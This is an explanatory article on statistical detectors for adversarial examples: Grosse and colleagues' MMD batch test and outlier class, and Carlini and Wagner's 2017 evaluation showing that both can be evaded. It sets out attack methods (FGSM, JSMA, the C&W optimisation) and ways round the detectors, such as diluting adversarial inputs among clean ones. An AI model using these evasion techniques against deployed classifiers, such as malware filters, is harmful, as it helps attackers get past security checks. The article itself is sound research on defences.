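# Statistical detection of adversarial examples: the 2017 proposals of Grosse and co-authors and what became of them

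## Background: adversarial examples, detection and two-sample tests

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier is a trained program that sorts inputs into categories, such as a neural network that names the object in a photograph or a filter that separates harmless Android applications from malicious ones. Statistical detection is one defense against such inputs. It checks whether incoming data follow the same distribution as clean, unmanipulated inputs, and does not try to correct the classifier's mistakes.

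In February 2017, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues proposed two detectors in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. One is a statistical test that examines inputs in batches, and the other is an extra output class that a classifier learns to assign to single adversarial examples. In May, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that a stronger attack evaded the test and that the extra class hardly hindered an attacker who knew about it. Researchers have since continued to develop statistical tests, using better statistics. The dispute depends on the attacks of the time and on how a two-sample test is calculated.

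### What an adversarial example looks like

MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, is the usual illustration. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so a network receives it as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the network correctly labels an image as a 0, but labels it as a 7 after an attacker changes a few dozen pixels. A person still sees a 0 with some specks around it. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to alter digits of each class so that a network would assign them to each of the other classes. They succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 per image.

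Researchers call the size of the change the distortion. They mostly measure it by the L2 norm, the Euclidean distance between the original and the changed input, or by the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any one feature.

Adversarial examples also arise outside image classification, for instance in malware detection. A malware filter receives an application as a list of features, such as the system calls it makes. If an attacker can alter that list until the filter outputs "benign", the malicious program gets through, so attackers here have an obvious reason to try. Their changes must keep the malicious behavior working, whereas changes to an image must go unnoticed by people.

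Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can typically only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks can still work because adversarial examples transfer, which means that an input that fools one model often fools another with a different architecture or different training data. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its parameters, and try the resulting examples on the target.

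### FGSM and JSMA

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a cost J, which measures how far the output for an input x is from the correct label y. FGSM applies the same calculus to the input. The attacker holds the parameters fixed, computes the gradient of the cost with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign, and shifts each pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the cost:

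$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

One gradient computation is enough, and before any clipping to the valid pixel range the L-infinity distortion is ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the success of such a crude step by the nearly linear behavior of neural networks. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every input changes by ε with the same sign as its weight, the sum increases by ε × m × n. The change to any one pixel stays small, but the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels, and even a small image has hundreds.

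With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout neural network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Although this ε is a quarter of the brightness range, people can still read the altered images easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color images of ten kinds of object, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

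The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), introduced by Papernot and colleagues, changes a few pixels by a large amount. The attacker picks a target label, say 7, and computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. The attacker uses it to build a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly brightening it would raise the output for 7 and lower the outputs for the other digits. A pixel that doesn't do both scores zero. Very few single pixels do both, so the MNIST version scores pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and a total of +0.1 for the other classes, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but the pair does because its sums are 4.5 and −5.9. The attack brightens the best pair, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats until the network outputs 7 or the distortion reaches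 a preset limit.

By early 2017, FGSM and JSMA were standard tests of a defense. Grosse and colleagues used the implementations in cleverhans, a public software library of attacks. Carlini and Wagner, who had developed a stronger iterative attack, considered both too weak for evaluating a defense.

### The turn to detection

The first defenses were designed to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. In adversarial training, the defender generates such examples during training and teaches the network their true labels. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9% this way. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, which makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in the input.

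Neither defense remained effective when the attack changed. Grosse and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which a defense makes adversarial examples harder to find with existing techniques but leaves the model's errors in place. An attacker can still find adversarial examples on an auxiliary model and use them against the defended one. A hint of this already appears in the results of Goodfellow and colleagues. FGSM examples computed on the undefended network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples computed on the adversarially trained network itself. The gap is small, but in that experiment the attacker did no worse without knowing the defended model's parameters.

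Detection looked easier than correct classification, because a detector only has to flag the input so that the system can refuse it, not recover the right label. Several groups had this idea within about a year. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) examined, among other things, the later principal components of an image, which are directions along which clean images hardly vary. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) used a cascade of simple classifiers on the outputs of a network's convolutional layers. Metzen and co-workers attached a detection network to the inner layers. Feinman and co-workers measured how typical an input's hidden-layer output was and how much the prediction varied under random dropout. Gong and co-workers trained a separate classifier to tell clean inputs from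 adversarial ones.

Grosse and colleagues went to classical statistics, which already had a tool for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same distribution.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares two sets of data, X and Y. Here, X holds clean inputs and Y is the suspect batch. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. The tester computes a statistic that tends to be larger the more the sets differ, and then the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The tester fixes a threshold in advance, typically 0.05 or 0.01, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The threshold caps the false positive rate, so at 0.05 a valid test flags at most about one clean batch in twenty.

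Test power is the probability that the test detects a difference when there is one. A test is consistent if, for any two distributions that differ, its power tends to 1 as the samples grow. This property is attractive to a defender, but it doesn't determine how large the samples must be. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that no test can guarantee a given power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about how the distributions differ.

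Batches of 50 illustrate their counterexample. Suppose 2,500 images are drawn from a distribution p, and let q be the distribution that picks one of those 2,500 at random. The two distributions differ, because q can produce only those images. But about six in ten batches of 50 from q contain no repeats, and a batch without repeats looks exactly like 50 fresh draws from p, so no test can tell them apart. A consistent test may therefore still miss adversarial examples at every batch size a defender can practically use.

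### Maximum mean discrepancy

The statistic that Gretton and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Imagine searching for a function that takes high values on data from one distribution and low values on data from the other. The MMD is the largest gap between the two average values that any function in a chosen class can achieve. For a suitable class (the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) the search has an exact solution, and all it requires is a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. With m points in X and n in Y, the sample version is

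$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

The statistic is the mean similarity within X, plus the mean similarity within Y, minus twice the mean similarity between X and Y. If X and Y come from the same distribution, points should resemble members of the other set about as much as members of their own, so the statistic should be near zero.

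Grosse and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the bandwidth σ controls. With this kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are the same. This isn't true of every kernel; with a polynomial kernel of degree two, for instance, the MMD is also zero between different distributions that share a mean and a variance.

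As a small example of computing the squared MMD, let X = {0, 1} and Y = {2, 3}. With σ = 1, the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2), so points at distance 0, 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Counting each point's pairing with itself, the mean similarity within X is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803, and the mean within Y is the same. The mean similarity between X and Y is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.162.

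A permutation test checks whether 1.162 is large by shuffling the labels X and Y among the four points. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels carry no information, and every split of the points into two pairs was equally likely.

| Split | Mean within first pair | Mean within second pair | Mean across | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.222 | 1.162 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.458 | 0.220 |
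| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.506 | 0.803 | 0.371 | 0.567 |

Either pair in each of the three splits could be labeled X, so there are six labelings. Two of them reach the observed value, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The test cannot reject the null hypothesis, even though the sets do not overlap.

The same points show how the bandwidth σ affects the test. At σ = 0.1 the kernel similarity between distinct points is almost zero, so all three splits give 1.000 and the test cannot tell them apart. At σ = 10 all the similarities are close to one, and the three values shrink to 0.039, 0.010 and 0.0003. The smallest value is for {0, 3} and {1, 2}, which have the same mean but different spreads, because a very wide kernel detects little besides a difference in means. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample (1.5 here), which they call a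 heuristic. Gao, Liu and colleagues later argued in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) that the choice of kernel matters a good deal for images.

### How many inputs a test needs

Larger sets have too many splits to list, so the tester draws shuffles at random. If b out of B shuffles match or beat the observed statistic, Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend a p-value of (b + 1)/(B + 1), which counts the original arrangement as one of the possibilities. The plain fraction b/B is too small. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, using it raises the real false positive rate to 2/21, or 9.5%. With thousands of shuffles, the error hardly matters for a single test.

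Small samples limit how low the p-value can go, however many shuffles are used. When the two groups are of equal size and swapping them leaves the statistic unchanged, as with the MMD, the smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of labelings. With one input per group the p-value is always 1, with three it is at least 0.10 (20 labelings), and with four it is at least 0.029 (70 labelings). A test at the 0.05 level therefore needs at least four inputs per group to reject, and with exactly four it rejects only if the true split gives a larger statistic than every other split.

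Unequal groups partly solve this problem. Comparing one suspicious input with 19 clean ones gives 20 labelings with no mirror images, so the p-value can just reach 0.05 if the suspicious input stands out more than each of the others. Gretton and colleagues treat this as outlier detection, a special case of the two-sample problem. It is poorly suited to adversarial examples because each one is designed to lie close to some clean input, so there is little reason to expect it to stand out most among 20 inputs. With a single input, there is also no batch over which a slight shift could add up. Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test on single inputs, along with other simple outlier detectors, and found that many of these methods could not handle high-dimensional data with good confidence.

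## February 2017: the batch test and the outlier class

### Why adversarial examples should be detectable

Each class, such as the digit 7, has a real distribution of inputs. A classifier trained on limited data only approximates it, and Grosse and colleagues call this approximation the learned distribution. An altered 7 is still a 7, so it fits the real distribution. But they argue that it can't follow the learned distribution, because then the classifier would label it correctly. Adversarial examples must therefore have a distribution of their own, and a consistent two-sample test will detect the difference given enough of them.

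This argument has a gap. A two-sample test needs data from both distributions, but the learned distribution exists only implicitly, in the model's parameters. The experiments instead compare adversarial examples with training data, which come from the real distribution that adversarial examples are supposed to be consistent with.

The conclusion still follows from a different argument, which Grosse and colleagues do not make. A good MNIST classifier errs with probability about 0.01 on clean digits and close to 1 on successful adversarial examples, since an attack succeeds only if the classifier errs. Two distributions on which the same classifier has such different error rates must be very different. Gao and colleagues also concluded, from later experiments, that clean and adversarial data follow different distributions.

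However, checking whether the classifier is wrong requires the correct label, and a defender who had that label would not need the classifier. A practical test has to detect the difference in some other way, and the argument does not guarantee that a particular test will succeed.

The MMD with a Gaussian kernel has a particular handicap here, because the functions in its class are all smooth. Between two inputs at Euclidean distance d, none of them can change by more than d/σ, where σ is the bandwidth. So if an attack moves inputs by d on average, the MMD between the clean inputs and their altered versions obeys

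$$\mathrm{MMD} \le \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

no matter how many labels the attack flips. A function equal to 1 where the classifier errs and 0 elsewhere would show a gap of about 0.99, but it has to jump from 0 to 1 between a clean input and its altered copy. If the two are close together relative to σ, no function in the class can do that.

High dimension also weakens the MMD test. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014), Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues compared two Gaussian distributions whose means differed by one unit along a single coordinate, then added coordinates in which the two were identical. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, stayed constant, but the test's power fell at every bandwidth they tried. Images are not spherical Gaussians, so the result doesn't directly give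 the loss of power on MNIST's 784-pixel images.

The number of adversarial examples the test needs therefore has to be found by experiment. Grosse and colleagues' first hypothesis was that a limited number would be enough for the attacks that existed at the time.

### Three datasets and four attacks

Besides MNIST, the experiments used a malware dataset and a medical one. The malware dataset, DREBIN (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), contains 123,453 benign Android applications and 5,560 malicious ones. About 545,000 yes-or-no features describe each application, such as whether it requests permission to send text messages, calls a particular system function or contains a particular network address in its code. Grosse and colleagues cut these to 955 features to make the attacks faster. Their neural network classified 97.7% of the test applications correctly, only two percentage points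 more than a program that labeled everything benign would.

MicroRNA, the medical dataset, holds measurements from 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer patients. Each sample has only five features, the levels of five small RNA molecules. This makes the dataset a useful contrast to MNIST, where a two-sample test involves far more dimensions.

FGSM and JSMA supplied most of the adversarial examples. Two other attacks targeted simpler models. The attack on linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with a flat boundary, moves an input at right angles to that boundary. The attack on decision trees, which classify an input by testing one feature at a time, finds the nearest endpoint of the tree with a different label, changes the feature where the paths to the two endpoints diverge, and repeats this until the label flips. On MNIST, the decision tree attack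 changed one pixel on average.

The DREBIN results call for some caution. Every DREBIN feature is either 0 or 1, while FGSM and the SVM attack produce values in between. Grosse and colleagues note that such inputs are easy to spot without statistics, and they ran these attacks only to see how the detectors would respond. They also let the attacks change any feature, although some changes would break the malware in practice, because they wanted to test the detectors against a stronger attacker.

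### The distances and the test

Before running any test, Grosse and colleagues used the MMD and the energy distance to measure how far each attack moved the MNIST data. The energy distance is closely related to the MMD but uses Euclidean distances between inputs instead of kernel scores. The values below are averages over random samples of 1,000 digits. The last column gives the smallest batch at which the test, described below, reliably detected the attack.

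| Digits compared with the training data | MMD | Energy distance | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test digits | 130.85 | 0.105 | – |
| FGSM, ε = 0.275 | 213.97 | 0.603 | 50 |
| SVM attack, ε = 0.25 | 186.32 | 0.524 | 10 |
| JSMA | 137.63 | 0.140 | 100 |
| Decision-tree attack | 130.71 | 0.100 | not detected |
| Mirrored digits | 135.00 | 0.306 | – |
| Blurred digits | 128.52 | 1.021 | – |

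With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD defined earlier cannot exceed 2, so the published values must be on some other scale and can only be compared with each other. Examples from FGSM and the SVM attack stand out clearly from the clean digits, those from JSMA barely stand out, and those from the decision-tree attack don't stand out at all.

The last two rows involve no attack. Blurring the digits raised the energy distance to 1.021, well above the value for any attack, and even mirroring them had a larger effect than JSMA. A large distance is therefore a sign that the data have changed, but not necessarily through tampering, so a detector built on it could flag harmless images from a badly focused camera.

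The test used the MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the raw features (pixel values for MNIST). It doesn't use the classifier, so the same test can protect any model. For each run, Grosse and colleagues drew equally large random samples of clean and adversarial inputs and used 10,000 bootstrap rounds to estimate the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis. They describe bootstrapping as drawing from the data with replacement, whereas Carlini and Wagner, as well as Gao and colleagues, describe the procedure as the shuffling of a permutation test. The difference is unlikely to matter much at these batch sizes.

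Grosse and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.05. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected the null hypothesis in all 200 repetitions, each on fresh random samples. A test that meets this criterion very probably has a power of at least 98%.

Clean batches passed about 95% of the time at every batch size. This is the expected pass rate with a threshold of 0.05, which allows about 5% false positives, though Grosse and colleagues interpret it as confident recognition of clean data. A service that checked 1,000 clean batches a day would have to investigate about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce them, but the test would then need larger batches to detect adversarial examples as reliably.

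### Batch sizes

On MNIST, the test confidently detected FGSM examples in batches of 50 and JSMA examples in batches of 100. It failed on the decision-tree attack. This order is consistent with the bound d/σ. An FGSM step of 0.275 on all 784 pixels moves an image by up to 0.275 × 28 = 7.7 in Euclidean distance. JSMA changed about 16 pixels, each by at most 1, so it moved an image by at most about 4 on average. Changing a single pixel moves an image by at most 1.

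The test needed only ten inputs to detect the SVM attack, even though FGSM produced the larger distances in the table. This is probably because a linear model uses the same weights for every input. For a given source and target class, the attack therefore shifts all inputs in the same direction, and the shifts add up across a batch. For a neural network, the direction depends on the input, so the shifts partly cancel out.

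The other two datasets gave similar numbers. On DREBIN, batches of 50 were enough to detect FGSM, JSMA and the decision-tree attack, and batches of ten were enough for the SVM attack. JSMA and the decision-tree attack changed only two features per application, so the test could detect small changes in binary data. On MicroRNA, it needed batches of 50 for FGSM and the decision-tree attack and batches of ten for JSMA. The SVM attack did too little damage to the classifier on this dataset to be worth testing.

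Grosse and colleagues then tried to reduce the batch sizes by testing one class at a time. One version compares adversarial examples with clean inputs of their original class, and the other with clean inputs of the class the classifier wrongly assigned. For JSMA on MNIST, the test needed 100 inputs with the original class and 50 with the assigned class. The test did not detect the decision-tree attack with the original class, but needed only 50 inputs to detect it with the assigned class. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assigned class works better, except for FGSM on MNIST.

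The assigned class is also the only one a defender knows. The improvement probably comes mostly from the wrong labels, not from traces of the attack. Adversarial examples that a classifier labels as 7 are pictures of other digits, so a batch of them would differ from a batch of real 7s even if no pixels had been changed. That would explain why a test that had failed on one-pixel changes now succeeds. Clean digits that the classifier misread would trigger it as well. A positive result can still be useful, but it is evidence of mislabeling in general.

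### Batches that are only partly adversarial

In these experiments, each suspect batch was either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. But an attacker who knows about the test can hide a few adversarial examples among many clean inputs. Grosse and colleagues tried such mixtures and found that the test lost power as the share of clean inputs rose, particularly in small batches. Combining several attacks in one batch also weakened detection when one of them was hard to detect by itself.

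By the definition of the MMD, if a share π of the batch is adversarial, the MMD between the batch's distribution and the clean one is π times what it would be for a fully adversarial batch. Gretton and colleagues prove that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. To make up for the dilution, the batch therefore has to grow by a factor of about 1/π².

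Suppose a test needs 50 inputs when all of them are adversarial. If only one in five is adversarial, the test needs roughly 50 × 25 = 1,250 inputs, of which 250 are adversarial. At one in ten, it needs about 5,000, of which 500 are adversarial. Diluting the attack therefore forces the defender to collect more data and lets the attacker submit more adversarial examples before the test detects the attack. These figures are approximate because the theorem concerns large samples, but they suggest that an attacker could get around the test simply by spreading adversarial examples out among normal inputs.

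Grosse and colleagues argue that in theory no attacker can fool the test, because any set of adversarial examples is distributed differently from clean data. They add that this requires enough inputs, possibly infinitely many. Even when the test correctly flags a batch, it does not show which inputs are adversarial. The second detector was meant to identify them.

### Training an outlier class

An MNIST network normally has ten outputs, one per digit. The version with an outlier class has an eleventh for adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues built it in four steps:

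1. Train an ordinary classifier on the clean training data.
2. Attack this classifier, using the training inputs as starting points.
3. Label all the resulting adversarial examples as members of the new class.
4. Train a new classifier on the clean and adversarial inputs together, in batches that are two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial.

A network with an outlier class only has to detect that an image of a 7 has been altered, whereas adversarial training requires it to still classify the image as a 7. The outlier class can be used to check each input individually, without a batch at test time.

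Grosse and colleagues evaluated the defended model in a white-box setting, using its parameters to compute new adversarial examples from test data. They counted the model as correct if it assigned an adversarial example to either the outlier class or the example's original class.

On MNIST the results were good. The share of FGSM examples that the model put into the outlier class rose with the step size ε, from 99.78% at 0.2 to 99.91% at 0.275 and 100% at 0.5. The model also put 83.76% of JSMA examples into that class when the attack could change up to 80 pixels. The average number of pixels that JSMA changed rose from 16.1 to 22.2.

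FGSM is easy for this defense to stop, however, because it pushes an input away from the correct label without aiming at any other. When the model has an outlier class, the push can move the input into that class, and a larger push may move it further in. JSMA aims at a chosen label, which is closer to what an attacker trying to avoid the outlier class would do, and about one JSMA example in six got past the defense.

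The defense slightly lowered accuracy on clean digits, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, depending on the training. The model put about 0.5% of clean digits in the outlier class. After training on JSMA examples, many of its errors were outlier classifications, which may be preferable to confidently wrong digits when the input can be checked again.

On the MicroRNA dataset, a neural network with an outlier class handled 99.3% of the strongest FGSM examples correctly, but a logistic regression handled only 12.8% correctly. Grosse and colleagues attributed the lower figure to the limited capacity of logistic regression, which is a simpler, linear model.

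### What "150% more perturbation" refers to

Grosse and colleagues state in their abstract that the augmented model either detects more than 80% of adversarial examples or increases the perturbation an attacker must add by more than 150%. The second figure refers to DREBIN, where the network assigned none of the JSMA examples to the outlier class. JSMA fooled the original network almost every time and succeeded just as often against the network with an outlier class, but the average number of features it had to change rose from 2.3 to 5.8, an increase of 152%.

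How hard this is for an attacker depends on the features. Some changes are easy, because an application can request a permission it never uses, while others might require rewriting the malware. Either way, 5.8 is a small number out of 955. Training against FGSM on DREBIN also had almost no effect, with the network's accuracy on such examples going from 7.7% to 7.8%.

To test whether the binary data or the strength of JSMA had caused the poor result, Grosse and colleagues wrote a deliberately weaker version of the attack, which needed to change 6.6 features on average, and trained the outlier class on its output. After that training, the weaker attack could not produce any adversarial examples, even when allowed to change up to 90 features. So an outlier class can work on binary data, at least against a weak attack that the defender has trained on.

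### Black-box attacks

Earlier defenses had failed against adversarial examples made on another model, so Grosse and colleagues tested theirs against such examples too. They gave the attacker a substitute model trained on the same data as the target, which is more than a black-box attacker would usually have. They tried substitutes with and without an outlier class.

On MNIST, the target model put practically all FGSM examples with ε = 0.275 into its outlier class. It detected 97% of the JSMA examples made on the substitute without an outlier class and 92.85% of those made on the substitute with one. Both rates are higher than the 83.76% for direct attacks. This is evidence against gradient masking as the explanation for the detector's success, because masking typically leaves a model more vulnerable to transferred examples than to direct ones.

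The gap between the two substitutes was much wider on DREBIN. The target caught 98.6% of the JSMA examples from the plain substitute, but only 47.9% of those from the substitute with an outlier class, and about 36% of the latter fooled it. The 98.6% figure probably overstates how well the defense works, because the target had learned its outlier class from attacks on a plain model trained on the same data, and examples from the plain substitute closely resemble those training examples. The 47.9% figure is the relevant one, because an attacker who knows about the defense would include an outlier class in the substitute.

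In the MicroRNA experiments, a logistic regression target got only 12% of the strongest FGSM examples right when the substitute was a neural network with an outlier class. This is well below the 60% that Grosse and colleagues give as the worst-case detection accuracy for these experiments.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The outlier class was meant to hold every input that doesn't come from the distributions the model has learned. To find out whether it generalizes that far, Grosse and colleagues trained it on MNIST adversarial examples from one attack and tested it on examples from the other.

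A model trained on JSMA examples put 96.6% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.275 into the outlier class, and 77.16% of those with ε = 0.1. But a model trained on FGSM examples classified just 9.63% of JSMA examples correctly, and Grosse and colleagues call it only slightly more robust than a model with no defense. They suggest that FGSM moves inputs far from all the legitimate classes, while JSMA moves them close to another class. Training only on FGSM examples would therefore not force a model to learn a tight boundary around the digits.

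The most important warning in Grosse and colleagues' data is that the outlier class learned to recognize the output of particular attacks, and whatever lay further out in the same direction, rather than a property common to all adversarial examples. A defender would therefore have to train on the most evasive attack available, which was neither FGSM nor JSMA. Grosse and colleagues cite the stronger attack that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2016, but did not include it in their February experiments.

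## May to October 2017: Carlini and Wagner's evaluation

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, including both methods of Grosse and colleagues, by attacking them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with their own C&W attack. None of the ten withstood an attacker who knew the detector's parameters. Three of the detectors train a neural network to recognize adversarial examples, three use principal components, two compare distributions, one blurs the image, and one adds randomness to the network.

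### The C&W attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had developed the attack to test defensive distillation. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded every time.

FGSM takes one step of a fixed size, and JSMA commits to a few pixels at a time. The C&W attack instead searches for the closest image x′ to the original x that the network assigns to a chosen wrong label t. The L2 version, which matters here, uses gradient descent to minimize

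$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a constant c times a loss that reaches its minimum when the chosen label wins:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The values Z(x′) are the network's logits, the raw scores it computes for the labels before turning them into probabilities. Suppose the original image is a 0, the target is 7, and the network currently scores the 0 at 9 and the 7 at 6, with everything else lower. The loss is then 3. With κ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum of zero once the 7's score equals the highest score among the other labels, after which the attack only reduces the distortion. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the 7 leads by κ. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which needs more distortion but transfers better to other models.

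The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, minimizing their sum leaves the image unchanged, with its correct label. If c is too large, the search gives too much weight to reaching the target label and changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. The 2016 experiments used 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 gradient steps.

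Using logits instead of probabilities makes a considerable difference. Of the seven losses that Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst was the cross-entropy loss that earlier work had mostly suggested, which led to about three times as much distortion as the best. Small changes to a confidently classified image hardly affect the probabilities, but closer to the decision boundary they have a strong effect. For one loss with this problem, the gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than around the original, so no single value of c could balance the two terms throughout the search.

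On an undefended MNIST network, the attack reached a randomly chosen wrong label with a mean L2 distortion of 1.76. The mean was 1.36 for the easiest wrong label, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that also minimizes L2 distortion.

### Three attackers

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The first is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and tries to fool them together. The third knows which detection method the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but lacks the detector's parameters and the exact training data. The third attacker therefore trains a substitute detector and uses it to construct adversarial examples, hoping they will transfer to the real one.

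The third attacker, who uses a substitute, is only worth testing against detectors that stop the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one. If the unaware attacker succeeds, the other two can use the same examples, and the detector has failed. If even the fully informed attacker fails, there is no point in trying the third.

Carlini and Wagner used a strict criterion for breaking a detector. The attack had to reduce detection to the level of random guessing even if the defender tolerated a false positive rate of 50%. They point out that in practice a defender would probably need a false positive rate well below 1%, and an attacker might be content to succeed much less than half the time.

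### The batch test fails against an unaware attacker

Carlini and Wagner ran the MMD permutation test with 1,000 random splits to reproduce the February results. Clean test digits passed. The test rejected batches of 50 FGSM examples with ε = 0.275 and batches of 50 JSMA examples with 20 changed pixels, with p-values below 0.001.

The test did not detect C&W examples on MNIST with batches of 100, or on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images, the entire test set. The attacker had done nothing to evade the test. Conditions also favored the defender, because every image in the suspect batch was adversarial. Carlini and Wagner remark that this setup may be too generous to be practical.

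The small size of the changes explains the CIFAR-10 failure. On another CIFAR-10 network in the study, the mean L2 distortion of C&W examples was 0.169. Spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of an image, that is about 0.003 per value, less than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. By the bound d/σ, such a small shift keeps the MMD close to zero unless the bandwidth is also very small. Carlini and Wagner similarly explain that the test works directly on pixel values, so it is unlikely to detect slight changes to each image.

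The MNIST result is weaker evidence against statistical testing in general. C&W examples on MNIST were about 2 units from the originals, roughly half the distance that JSMA can cover by changing 16 pixels. If the MMD shrinks in the same proportion, the test would need about four times as many inputs as for JSMA, or around 400. This is a rough guess, because the bound gives the maximum MMD, not the actual one. Carlini and Wagner did not report results for larger MNIST batches or for other kernels, and Gao and colleagues later attributed part of the failure to the choice of kernel.

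Carlini and Wagner also describe comparing samples from the whole dataset. The class-by-class test from February, which also responds to wrong labels, might have done better on MNIST.

### The outlier class fails against an informed attacker

The outlier class did much better against the unaware attacker. Carlini and Wagner could not obtain the source code, so they rebuilt the method and confirmed that it detected nearly all FGSM and JSMA examples. They then gave the defender an advantage by training the network on examples of the stronger C&W attack, made from the MNIST training set. The network put 98.5% of new C&W examples into the outlier class and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% fooled it. Training on low-confidence examples was enough to detect high-confidence ones, and training on untargeted attacks was enough to detect targeted ones.

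So the method can learn to recognize C&W examples, at least on MNIST. Grosse and colleagues had not claimed robustness on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, and Carlini and Wagner found their attacks worked even better there.

In these detection tests, the attacker had computed the examples on the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner next gave the attacker the parameters of the defended MNIST network and ran the C&W attack on it directly. The attack succeeded 100% of the time. The mean L2 distortion was 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the outlier class raised the distortion by 8%.

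An attacker without the target network's parameters did almost as well. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained one network with an outlier class on each half. The attacker had full access to the first network and used it to create high-confidence adversarial examples. These fooled the second network 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3. The same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time with two networks that had no outlier class, at a distortion of 5.1.

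A distortion above 5 is large for MNIST. Elsewhere in the study, Carlini and Wagner say that people begin to notice the manipulation at 3.81. But nearly all of the distortion is needed to make an attack transfer between networks, with or without the outlier class.

In February, by contrast, the outlier class had caught 92.85% of the JSMA examples made on a comparable substitute. The difference is probably due to how confidently the substitute misclassifies the examples. JSMA stops as soon as the substitute gives the wrong label, so its examples have little margin when they are used on a slightly different network. In the C&W attack, the attacker can raise κ until the margin is large enough.

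Carlini and Wagner tested only image classifiers, so their results do not directly cover the malware and medical data. The C&W attack is designed for inputs that vary continuously, so it would need adapting for DREBIN's yes-or-no features. In the original experiments, though, the outlier class had already failed to detect direct JSMA attacks on DREBIN.

### Why the extra output gave so little protection

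A network with an outlier class is an ordinary classifier with one more output, so it has adversarial examples for the same reasons as any other network. For example, an attacker can alter a 0 so that the network labels it a 7. Because the network gives each image only one label, an attack that produces the label 7 also avoids the outlier class.

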